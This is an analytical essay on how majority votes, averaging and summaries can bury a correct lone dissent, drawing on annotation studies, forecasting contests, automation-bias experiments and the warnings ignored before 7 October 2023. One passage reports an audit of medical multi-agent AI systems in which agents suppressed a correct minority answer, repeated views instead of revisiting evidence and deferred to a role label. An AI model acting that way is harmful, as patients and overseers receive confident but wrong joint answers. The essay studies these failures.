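In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested a language model trained on the majority labels from HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training set. On new posts, the model gave the majority's answer for 80% of those on which the annotators had agreed, but for only 58% of those on which they had split. It gave a minority annotator's answer for 29% of the split posts. When it was wrong about a post on the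 line between hateful and offensive, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 71%.

The drop from 80% to 58% is hard to interpret. A label that won by two votes to one is less reliable than a unanimous one, so a model that disagrees with it may be right. The dataset also doesn't show whether the minority annotators were right. But Muhumuza and colleagues could test whether those annotators had been careless, because each annotator had highlighted the words that justified their label. In the disputes between "hateful" and "offensive", 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words. They had apparently read the post the same way but disagreed about what counts as hateful. Their disagreement resembles that of two analysts who agree on what a message means but not on how alarming it is. In the nickname example, by contrast, one annotator knew something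 the others didn't.

Keeping the vote shares to preserve dissent has had mixed results. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model on vote shares, it still matched the majority on only 58% of the disputed posts. A version that learned each annotator's habits separately did slightly worse, at 55%, though it averaged the separate predictions at the end, which may have erased the minority views it had learned. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had more success with 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments that native speakers had labelled for sexism. Training on vote shares brought the models closer to the annotators on disputed comments, though they did somewhat worse on unanimous ones. But neither that method nor modelling each annotator reliably predicted which comments people would dispute, so an agency that wants to know where its annotators disagreed should keep the votes.

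Bazaid and Zubiaga also found that models with fairly similar overall scores made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, flagged too much as sexist, including religious advice on modesty. Smaller models trained for the task missed sexism that was only implied. As in the TIDE trials, the overall score did not show which kind of mistake was more common.

Medical facts are a closer parallel to warnings, because evidence can often settle who was right. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to health questions. At least two annotators read each of 1,741 sections. The annotators disagreed on 402 sections and unanimously found an error in only six. Medical experts then ruled on the disputed sections and on others that a language model had flagged.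 By those rulings, an annotator who reported an error was right 87% of the time, but each annotator caught only 21% of the errors. When professional fact-checkers ruled instead, the figures were 75% and 20%.

So a lone objection was usually right, and silence from the others meant little. If each annotator independently catches 21% of errors, the chance that at least one of three reports a given error is

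$$1-(1-0.21)^3 \approx 51\%$$

but the chance that at least two of them do is only 11%. With five annotators, the chance that somebody reports it rises to 69%, while the chance that a majority does falls below 7%. Hiring more annotators therefore helps if one report is enough to prompt a second look, and hurts if it takes a majority. Real errors vary in how easy they are to spot, which would bring these percentages closer together.

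Incomplete labels can also make a good detector look useless. Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 search for errors and first scored it only on sections where the annotators had been unanimous. By that standard, 2% of its reports were correct, and a manager would have thrown it out. Once the medical experts had ruled on the disputed sections, 90% were correct. The experts' rulings are open to doubt, since two experts who judged the same section disagreed 19% of the time. They had also read the annotators' and the model's comments before deciding, and some of those comments may have misled them.

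Dissent can even be lost before anyone expresses it. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that predicts which annotators will disagree with the eventual majority and cancels their assignments before they see the image. In simulations on logs from two large image collections, it removed more than 35% of the repeat labels and preserved over 99.9% of the majority's answers. The disagreement came mainly from ambiguous images, differences in skill and tiredness, so skipping their labels is probably sensible for a question like "is this a pedestrian?" But the 99.9% measures agreement with the majority, so it would be just as high if the cancelled annotators had been right every time.

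Other studies favour consensus. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, majority labels contained fewer false positives than any single annotator's, probably because inexperienced annotators overuse labels for fear of missing something. *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies* compared a model trained on experts' consensus with models trained on one expert each. The consensus model did better in most cases, even when tested against the individual expert's own labels. However, the consensus benchmark required only two of the five experts to agree, which is less than a majority. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out conditions under which a majority vote gives the lowest possible error. Voting works well when several competent people look at the same evidence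 and make different mistakes, but it does not preserve the judgment of the one annotator who recognises the nickname.

### When the analyst sees a score first

Even a well-trained program can influence the people who use it. TIDE, for instance, can show an analyst the team's combined ratings next to her own. If she sees that her nine colleagues are at 1% and lowers her estimate from 40% to 10%, it is still ten times theirs. But the average of the ten falls from 4.9% to 1.9%, just below the 2% threshold, so nobody makes the check. She may have good reason to lower her estimate, since nine colleagues could know something she doesn't. But the program now counts their opinion ten times, because her estimate reflects it too.

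Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to advice in a military task. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore it when its advice is worth considering. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant practised identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, then judged ten more under time pressure. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly chosen to be correct or incorrect.

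Participants changed their answers in 23% of the roughly 80,000 rounds with advice. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so this isn't an error rate. The participants were also nearly guessing, so they had little reason to insist on their own answers. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when chance would give 2.5. The effect didn't depend on the adviser being a machine. When the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and trained, people switched slightly more often for a human than for an algorithm.

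Among people receiving AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

Professional analysts probably resemble military trainees more than the general public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates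 of about 8% and 18% for the rounds in which the advice was wrong.

The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference in skill. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing as when testing was still under way. It is reasonable to trust a well-tested adviser more, but the result also suggests that an agency could make analysts more likely to follow a score by telling them how thoroughly it had tested the software.

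Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This would count against worries about automation bias, but the figure is probably too high. They describe their sample as rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they count 516 such rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in 44% of them, or 519). If the sample includes all of those rounds, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

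People sometimes reject good advice from machines. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification and a habit of relying on its automated settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

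The aircraft experiments did not test the mistake that matters most for a lone warning, which is never reading it. Every participant saw an aircraft and had to identify it, whereas an analyst may never open a message that software ranks 4,000th. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure failures to act when the automation raises no alert. They also cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A triage program that is nearly always right could therefore make its rare misses harder to catch.

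Seeing colleagues' numbers can have a similar effect, even without software. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the number of certain crimes in Switzerland, five times for each question. Some saw the other participants' earlier answers or their average, and others saw neither. Among those who saw them, estimates moved closer together and people grew more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The researchers paid for accuracy, so the students had no obvious reason to agree out of politeness. None of them was a specialist, though, and seeing the team's ratings did help TIDE's volunteers.

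An analyst can also keep her estimate and never mention the reason for it. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 how easily this happens. They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom had the strongest profile. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. When each member knew only some of that candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did, even though the four members together still had all the facts.

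Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each person in a discussion has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that a fact comes up when *n* people know it is

$$1-(1-0.3)^n$$

If each analyst has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all ten know has a 97% chance of coming up. A fact that only one of them knows, such as whose voice is on the recording, has a 30% chance. The group can then spend an hour on what everybody had already read and think it has been thorough. But Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that the shared ones pointed to the wrong candidate, and in ordinary work the shared facts will more often point the right way.

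Language models add another kind of advice because they supply reasons as well as scores. Munir and colleagues describe a shift in annotation from writing labels to checking labels that a machine has proposed. In the research they reviewed, workers were significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing. An analyst who edits an AI "coworker's" draft is in much the same position.

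But machine advice can also keep a warning from being lost. The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study first judged each section alone, then read comments from the annotators and GPT-5, then gave a final answer. Some who had initially seen no error changed their minds after reading them. A comment that points to a particular sentence gives the expert something to check, which a bare score doesn't. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could also sway experts. They had no comparison group of experts who reconsidered without comments, so they can't say how many changes the comments caused, or how many were improvements.

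### What the summary leaves out

Once analysts have given their views, somebody has to condense them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models on this task with 1,000 written opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question at once. The researchers then used a separate model, which they had trained on people's ratings of summaries, to score from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's view.

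The researchers identified minorities in two ways. They counted participants who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and they used software to find opinions that were unusual in wording and content among people with the same stance or topic. The software picked out 108 such opinions on tariffs. Every model represented the self-identified minority less well than it did everyone else, by up to 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the AI question. Most models also represented the unusual opinions less well, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

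These gaps are small but probably not accidental, since randomly chosen groups of the same sizes differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. For scale, the overall scores of the 18 models in the study's main comparison ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. However, the scoring model's correlation with human ratings is only about 0.48. A summary of public opinion also arguably should give less space to views that few people hold. An official looking for warnings has different needs, because one analyst's report of a bomb matters more than forty reports of nothing significant.

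Fewer than one in ten of the people in either minority belonged to both. Many people who thought they were alone had written something quite ordinary, while most people with rare arguments didn't realise their arguments were rare. An agency that asks its analysts whether they dissent will therefore find different warnings from one that searches their reports for unusual content.

Some of the self-identified minority wrote hesitantly, saying for example that they weren't sure what tariffs would do and that more data was needed. The researchers suggest that models overlook such writing more easily, although they offer examples rather than a test. If they are right, an analyst's doubt could lower her estimate, then reduce her weight in the average, and then keep her view out of the summary.

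Researchers can check whether a summary dropped the correct view if they use medical questions with known answers, but not if they use public opinions on tariffs. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) audited 14,400 cases across six systems in which several AI agents take roles such as radiologist or surgeon, discuss a case and produce a joint answer. They used an automated auditor that read the discussions without interfering.

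A correct minority was suppressed in 5.11% of the audited cases, meaning that a minority of agents had given the right answer but the step that combined the answers kept the majority's wrong one. In one of these cases, a minority of agents noticed enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the final answer followed two agents who had called the ventricles normal.

A correct dissenter's risk of being overruled must be higher than 5.11%, because that figure covers many cases that will have had no correct minority to overrule. Zhu and colleagues don't give that risk. The rate they do report was just under 4% when the agents' answers were first combined and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. More discussion may have made things worse, but the cases that went to a second or third round were probably more disputed and so offered more chances to overrule someone.

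The discussions added little. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views when they should have gone back to the evidence. Some agents also agreed on an answer for conflicting reasons. In one case, three specialist agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their answers attributed the conflict to terminology. A reader who saw only the vote would have thought that three agents had independently confirmed the answer.

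Agents' roles, as well as numbers, displaced evidence. In 28.76% of cases, the system treated an agent's role as sufficient reason to believe that agent. When two specialists gave the same answer about a pelvic scan, the system followed the agent labelled "Radiology" and gave a different one. Giving one agent extra weight can help a minority, but here the system based that weight on a job title.

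The auditor made mistakes as well. Medical experts checked 400 of its findings across ten kinds of failure, settling their disagreements by majority vote. They rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings and 6 of the 200 negative ones, so the true rate of suppressed minorities could be somewhat lower or higher than 5%.

Neither study involved intelligence analysts. Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at National Intelligence University, wrote about them in the CIA's journal in June 2026. She argues that earlier technology mostly changed the information analysts received, while generative AI takes part in the reasoning. It can suggest hypotheses and frame a problem before the analyst has settled on a view, and again at every later stage. Pfaff thinks this may push analysts towards the most common or mainstream interpretations, even though their professional standards value dissent.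 She also worries that junior analysts will have fewer of the conversations with mentors that teach them to judge evidence.

Pfaff argues this but reports no experiment comparing analysts who use AI with analysts who don't. Her concern is plausible, especially if a whole office starts from drafts by the same model, since everyone's draft would then have the same omissions. But an analyst could also ask that model for the five least popular explanations of a message, and it would produce them without the career risk a person might face. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what people ask for when they are short of time. A useful test would give two groups of analysts the same material, give only one group an AI draft, and count the unusual but well-founded hypotheses in each group's final text.

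## When is the majority right to outweigh the dissenter?

Someone who disagrees with nine competent colleagues is usually wrong, and combining judgments usually makes a group more accurate. Good evidence supports this, some of it from working intelligence analysts, but the evidence is weaker for a rare threat that only one analyst has noticed.

### Averaging cancels mistakes

In a study published in 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 British intelligence analysts an invented case. A detained person belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, and the analysts had to estimate the probability of each. They knew the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the detainee had. The researchers used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence,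 to calculate the correct answers from these figures, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

On average, the analysts' probabilities were off by 0.23, or 23 percentage points. Much of this error arose because the four probabilities didn't add up to 100%, as they should. Their average total was 154% in one half of the sample and 177% in the other. When the researchers changed each analyst's numbers to the nearest set that added up to 100%, the error fell to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09. Groups of three achieved most of the gain from averaging, and larger groups brought no further significant improvement. Giving more weight to analysts with more coherent answers did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally, so this experiment doesn't support a rule that could penalise a dissenter.

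The half of the sample with the 177% total had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which analysts list the evidence and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis. American and British agencies teach it, but it did not improve accuracy here. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared it with a method based on Bayes' theorem. Neither technique improved accuracy or helped people handle correlated evidence, meaning clues that tend to occur together and so count for less than separate ones. As before, making the answers coherent and averaging them produced large gains. An agency could get much of this benefit by asking just three analysts instead of one.

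But the tribe task was unusually favourable to averaging. All the analysts had the same information, and the instructions mentioned a truth serum so that nobody would suspect the detainee of lying. The analysts could therefore disagree only if they reasoned differently from the same facts, and averaging cancels many of the resulting mistakes.

Part of the improvement had little to do with knowledge, either. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because it moved the figure for every tribe towards 25%. An analyst who ignored the evidence and answered 25% four times would have had an error of 0.135. One who repeated the tribes' population shares would have had an error of 0.095, nearly as good as all 50 analysts together. But larger groups of analysts also ranked the four tribes more accurately, while larger sets of random numbers did not, so the average did reflect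 some real knowledge.

The smallest correct answer was 8%, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare events. Even if it had included them, its measure of error would barely have registered mistakes in estimating them. Raising an estimate from 0.1% to 3% changes it by less than three percentage points, but that change would justify a check in the earlier example, where the threshold for checking was 2%.

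### What forecasting contests add

Forecasting contests use real events and often pool people with different information. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran one called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. The Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteer forecasters, competed in it. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) cites that project as showing that structured teams can be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

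Larger crowds can be well calibrated too. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million forecasts from four platforms and found that the probabilities closely matched how often events occurred, even long before the outcome. According to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, the crowds still tended to overestimate the chances of events in military conflicts and international relations and to underestimate those in elections. An agency that assumed a crowd's estimate of war was always too low would often correct it in the wrong direction.

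Good calibration isn't enough to find threats, though. If one message in a thousand precedes an attack, a program that gives every message a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish those messages from the rest.

Calibration is also hard to measure when a warning has no fixed date. A warning of an attack this year can come true in March, but nobody can call it wrong until the end of December. A manager who checks in June and counts only the settled cases will give the people who issued warnings too much credit. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) looked for this problem in 2,018 events on Metaculus, a forecasting website. When the researchers collected the data in August 2024, 35 of these events already had an outcome before their scheduled dates. Including those 35 visibly changed the measured calibration.

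The most direct comparison inside the US agencies is disputed. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported that a prediction market on a classified network was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. In a prediction market, people trade on whether events will happen, and the price serves as a pooled forecast. The reports seldom gave usable numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probability each implied. The analysts also gave their own forecast before reading each report.

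Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is...*, reanalyzed the data. The market had a Brier score of 0.188, where lower is better, and the probabilities the five analysts inferred from the reports scored 0.252. But the analysts' own first forecasts, made without any pooling, scored 0.194, which was not significantly different from the market. Their readings of the reports also correlated with their own opinions at 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Stastny and Lehner may therefore have measured five people's opinions as much as the reports. After seeing the reports, the analysts made forecasts that scored 0.150, slightly better than the market, although by then they had also considered newer information.

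Mandel is open to pooling, which his own experiment supported, but he points out that the market's users differed from ordinary analysts in several other ways. They volunteered, chose their own questions, decided when to forecast, and received clear feedback, any of which could have made them more accurate. He concludes that the data neither confirm nor rule out a benefit from the market, and proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way.

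Recent contests between people and AI programs suggest that the quality of a pooled forecast depends a good deal on whose forecasts go into it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind the professionals, nearly 12 points worse than the top ten bots.

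People with the best general forecasting records aren't always the right ones to trust about a surprise. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared specialists with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it happened, and specialists had given it 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Giving more weight to the people with the best records would have made these forecasts worse. However, the four results all reflect the same rapid progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasters also overestimated progress in climate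 technology.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose that *n* people answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each is right with probability *p*. For an odd number of people, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority in a group of nine is right 90% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, this figure approaches 100% as the group grows if each person is right more than half the time, and zero if each is right less than half the time. People don't all have to be equally accurate, but the question must have a right answer and their errors must be independent.

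When threats are rare, analysts can fail the condition about accuracy on real threats even though their overall accuracy is high. Suppose each analyst flags 30% of real threats and 1% of harmless reports, and one report in a thousand is a real threat. Each analyst is then right about 98.9% of all reports but only 30% of the real threats. A majority vote among nine such analysts would catch just 10% of the threats, and enlarging the group makes this worse, so a majority vote among 99 would catch practically none.

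Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, used the theorem to work out how often someone who consults several AI programs will see them disagree. They counted a panel as split only if at least two advisers took each side. With *K* independent advisers, each right with probability *p*, the chance of a split is

$$P_{\text{split}}=1-(1-p)^{K-1}(Kp+1-p)-p^{K-1}\bigl(K(1-p)+p\bigr)$$

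With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel splits in about 61% of cases. Another 27% have a lone dissenter, which Sasahara and colleagues don't count as a split, and only about 12% are unanimous. Disagreement is normal in a good panel, so an official shouldn't take it as a sign of incompetence.

A split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if the advisers' accuracy is below 80%. The reason is a race between two small probabilities. As the panel grows, the chance that there is no split shrinks roughly like $p^K$, and the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like $(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})^K$. The two shrink at the same rate when

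$$p=2\sqrt{p(1-p)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac45$$

If advisers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, 14 is the smallest panel in which a vote with at least two dissenters is more likely than a correct majority. With ties broken at random, the majority of such a panel is right 94% of the time on average, but only about 84% of the time when the vote is eight to six. A program that reports only the winning answer leaves out how close the vote was, and so how likely the answer is to be right.

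Under these assumptions, a lone dissenter in a large panel is almost certainly wrong, because everyone is equally accurate and nobody has private evidence. But real AI advisers often share training data and can make the same mistakes. In simulations, Sasahara and colleagues found that correlated advisers split less often than independent ones, so their agreement should be less reassuring. They also advise keeping a minority answer visible if it identifies a potentially serious risk. The case for this depends on how much harm missing the risk would cause, which a vote count doesn't measure.

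### One flag out of ten

Suppose that one of ten analysts flags a report and the others don't. As before, each flags 30% of real threats and 1% of harmless reports, and the chance of a threat before anyone reads the report is 1 in 1,000. A flag is 30 times as likely for a real threat as for a harmless report, so it multiplies the odds of a threat by 30. An analyst who reads the report and stays silent also provides evidence, but much less of it:

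$$\text{flag: }\frac{0.30}{0.01}=30 \qquad\qquad \text{silence: }\frac{0.70}{0.99}\approx0.71$$

Silence counts for little because these analysts miss 70% of real threats. It takes nearly ten silences to cancel one flag. If all ten judged the same evidence independently, nine silences come close:

$$30\times\left(\frac{0.70}{0.99}\right)^9\approx1.3$$

The probability of a threat is then about 0.13%, hardly more than before anyone looked and far below the 2% threshold for a check. If the other nine never saw the evidence, the factor stays at 30 and the probability is 2.9%, which is above the threshold even though the vote is still one to nine.

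| Silent analysts who judged the evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 2.9% |
| One | 21 | 2.1% |
| Two | 15 | 1.5% |
| Five | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| Nine | 1.3 | 0.13% |

What the silent analysts saw therefore matters more than how many there were. The silence of ninety colleagues who never opened the report would leave the probability at 2.9%, while the silence of two who read it carefully would bring it below the threshold. If nine colleagues all relied on one person's summary, their silence should count roughly as one person's, which makes the probability about 2.1%.

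The phrase "saw the evidence" also needs careful interpretation. In the "zero hour" example, the fifth analyst thought she recognised a voice. Colleagues who had read only a translation could judge the words but not the voice, so their silence would be weak evidence against her reason for alarm. If they had all listened to the recording and knew the planner's voice well, their silence would be strong evidence. Even then, they might all have struggled with the same poor recording, which would make their nine silences weaker evidence than nine independent ones. Most real cases will fall between 0.13% and 2.9%.

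The result also depends on how often the lone analyst raises false alarms. If she flags 10% of harmless reports instead of 1%, her flag multiplies the odds by only 3. The probability is then 0.3%, too low for a check even if nobody else has seen the evidence. A manager who overrules such an analyst may be judging her warnings correctly, provided that the manager has counted them and isn't relying on selective memory.

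### What false alarms cost

Using the same numbers, suppose an office receives 100,000 reports, of which 100 are real threats. All ten analysts judge every report independently, and the office checks every lone warning.

| Flags needed for a check | Real threats found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 97 | 9,552 |
| At least two | 85 | 426 |
| At least six, a majority | 5 | Practically none |

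Here the office should require two flags before running a check. Checking every lone flag would find 12 more threats but add more than 9,000 false alarms. At the earlier figures of $20,000 per check and $1 million saved per threat found, the extra checks would cost about $183 million and save about $12 million. A majority vote is also worse than the two-flag rule, because it would miss 80 threats that two flags would catch. The office should still check a lone flag when the other analysts hadn't seen the evidence.

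Checking flags that turn out to be false also makes people less willing to respond to later ones. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and about nine in ten participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. If officers did the same with lone flags that are right 2.9% of the time, they would check about 30 of every 1,029 flags, more or less at random. Those 1,029 flags would include 30 real threats, and the officers would find about one. This extrapolates well beyond the rates the experiment tested, but it shows how a system can raise a correct alarm that nobody acts on.

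Evidence from outside the laboratory points to the same effect. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of earlier tornado warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. They accounted for other differences between tornadoes and places, but an observational study can't rule out every other explanation.

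Professionals may cope better with false alarms. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 497 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and judge an alert within seconds. But an official who receives a vague warning about a plot usually has no such display, so the tornado evidence may be the closer comparison.

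The earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile can include this loss of trust. Let *c* again be the cost of a check and *L* the loss it would avert, and let *d* be the expected future loss because a false alarm makes people less responsive. The check is worth making if

$$pL>c+(1-p)d \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c+d}{L+d}$$

Suppose each false alarm makes staff one percentage point less likely to act on the next real threat. With $1 million at stake, *d* is $10,000, and the threshold rises from 2% to just under 3%. The lone flag at 2.9% then narrowly fails to justify a check.

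The size of *d* depends heavily on what an office does with a warning. If a technician compares two voice recordings and finds no match, few people will know, and their trust in the next warning will barely change. An airport closure that turns out to be unnecessary affects thousands of people, including officials who will have to decide on the next one. A lone warning can therefore justify a quiet check even when it is far too weak to justify a public alert.

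Telling people how likely a warning is to be right may also help. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them follow the advice more often and make better decisions. An officer who knows that a flag has a 3% chance of being right will expect about 33 of every 34 flags to come to nothing, and has less reason to lose faith in them when that happens.

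## What happened to the dissenting warnings in known intelligence failures?

After a successful surprise attack, investigators usually find that someone inside the system had expected it. Their reports show what that person knew, who read the warning and why it went no further. In most of the cases described here, a colleague or superior read the warning and either disagreed with it or did not pass it on, and no formula scored it.

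### 7 October 2023: a plan that the army had read

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports testimony to an army review panel that Israeli intelligence had known the outline of the plan since 2018 and had obtained a more detailed, operational version in May 2022. The plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall", set out how Hamas would overrun the Gaza Division, the force that guards the border, and attack Israeli territory.

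Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide for building up Hamas's forces, not something Hamas was about to attempt. Southern Command, the regional headquarters above the division, had prepared for a worst case in which several dozen attackers crossed the border at six to eight points. The plan went far beyond that. In July 2022 a senior operations officer ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but Ynet reports that no action followed. That November a Southern Command document of roughly 60 pages gave one page to a large above-ground assault and called it a "raid".

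Some officers who reviewed Hamas's plan in the year before the October 7 attack thought it was new, because nobody had told them its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the panel's discussions told Ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known that Hamas had been working on the plan for five or six years. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of the plan only after the war began. The head of the army's operations division never received a briefing on it either, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*.

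### V. and the officer who answered her

Only two or three relatively junior noncommissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, according to testimony to the panel. One was a Hamas specialist in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence branch, a woman whom the army identifies only as V. *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7* (Kempinski, 2026) describes an email V. sent on 6 July 2023 about an exercise in late May. In the exercise, two companies of Hamas's Nukhba force trained in front of senior commanders. The fighters used jeeps and motorcycles, practised shooting down aircraft, and took over a mock kibbutz, where they raised Hamas's flag over the synagogue.

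The exercise was evidence on the main point in dispute. An armed group can write a plan it cannot carry out, but V. could show that Hamas units were rehearsing this one. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes her writing in late September or early October that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" and that "the hour is ripe to warn the nation". She was confident about Hamas's abilities and intentions, though the published extracts give no date or probability for an attack.

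A lieutenant colonel answered one of an analyst's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." In October 2026 Israel's High Court allowed the press to name the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Aryeh Amidror. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that he called her scenario "completely imaginary". When she raised the alarm again in late September 2023, he told her that a raid was unlikely. He decided to discuss the matter after the holiday of Sukkot, but Hamas attacked as the holidays ended.

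Amidror disputes the charge that he dismissed her. Ganot (2026), in *'Targeted killing'*, reports his petition against his removal from the army. He says he had ordered Unit 8200 to analyse Hamas's exercises, and that the notorious exchange took place before the full analysis was out. In other messages he wrote that there was "quite a lot of gold here to mine" and that he meant "not to lower but to elevate". He says he was trying to separate what Hamas could really do from training meant to impress people or motivate its fighters, which was reasonable.

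V. was an obvious person to consult. But according to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026), Amidror did not invite her to the discussion he set up to challenge the division's assumptions, or let her present her assessment. The division's commander heard about the new intelligence only later. The court rejected Amidror's petition.

He also told the court that warning of war "is not the responsibility of division intelligence". The army replied that his job included warning. If he held his view in 2023, V. was sending her warnings to someone who didn't think he was responsible for escalating them.

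Conscripts who watched the border through cameras, many of them young women, had separate evidence. They reported Hamas fighters practising attacks on border posts and mock tanks. Southern Command's senior intelligence officer dismissed such reports as alarmist, according to Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*. Jones and Pinfold think hierarchy and sexism may have played a part but caution against placing too much weight on either.

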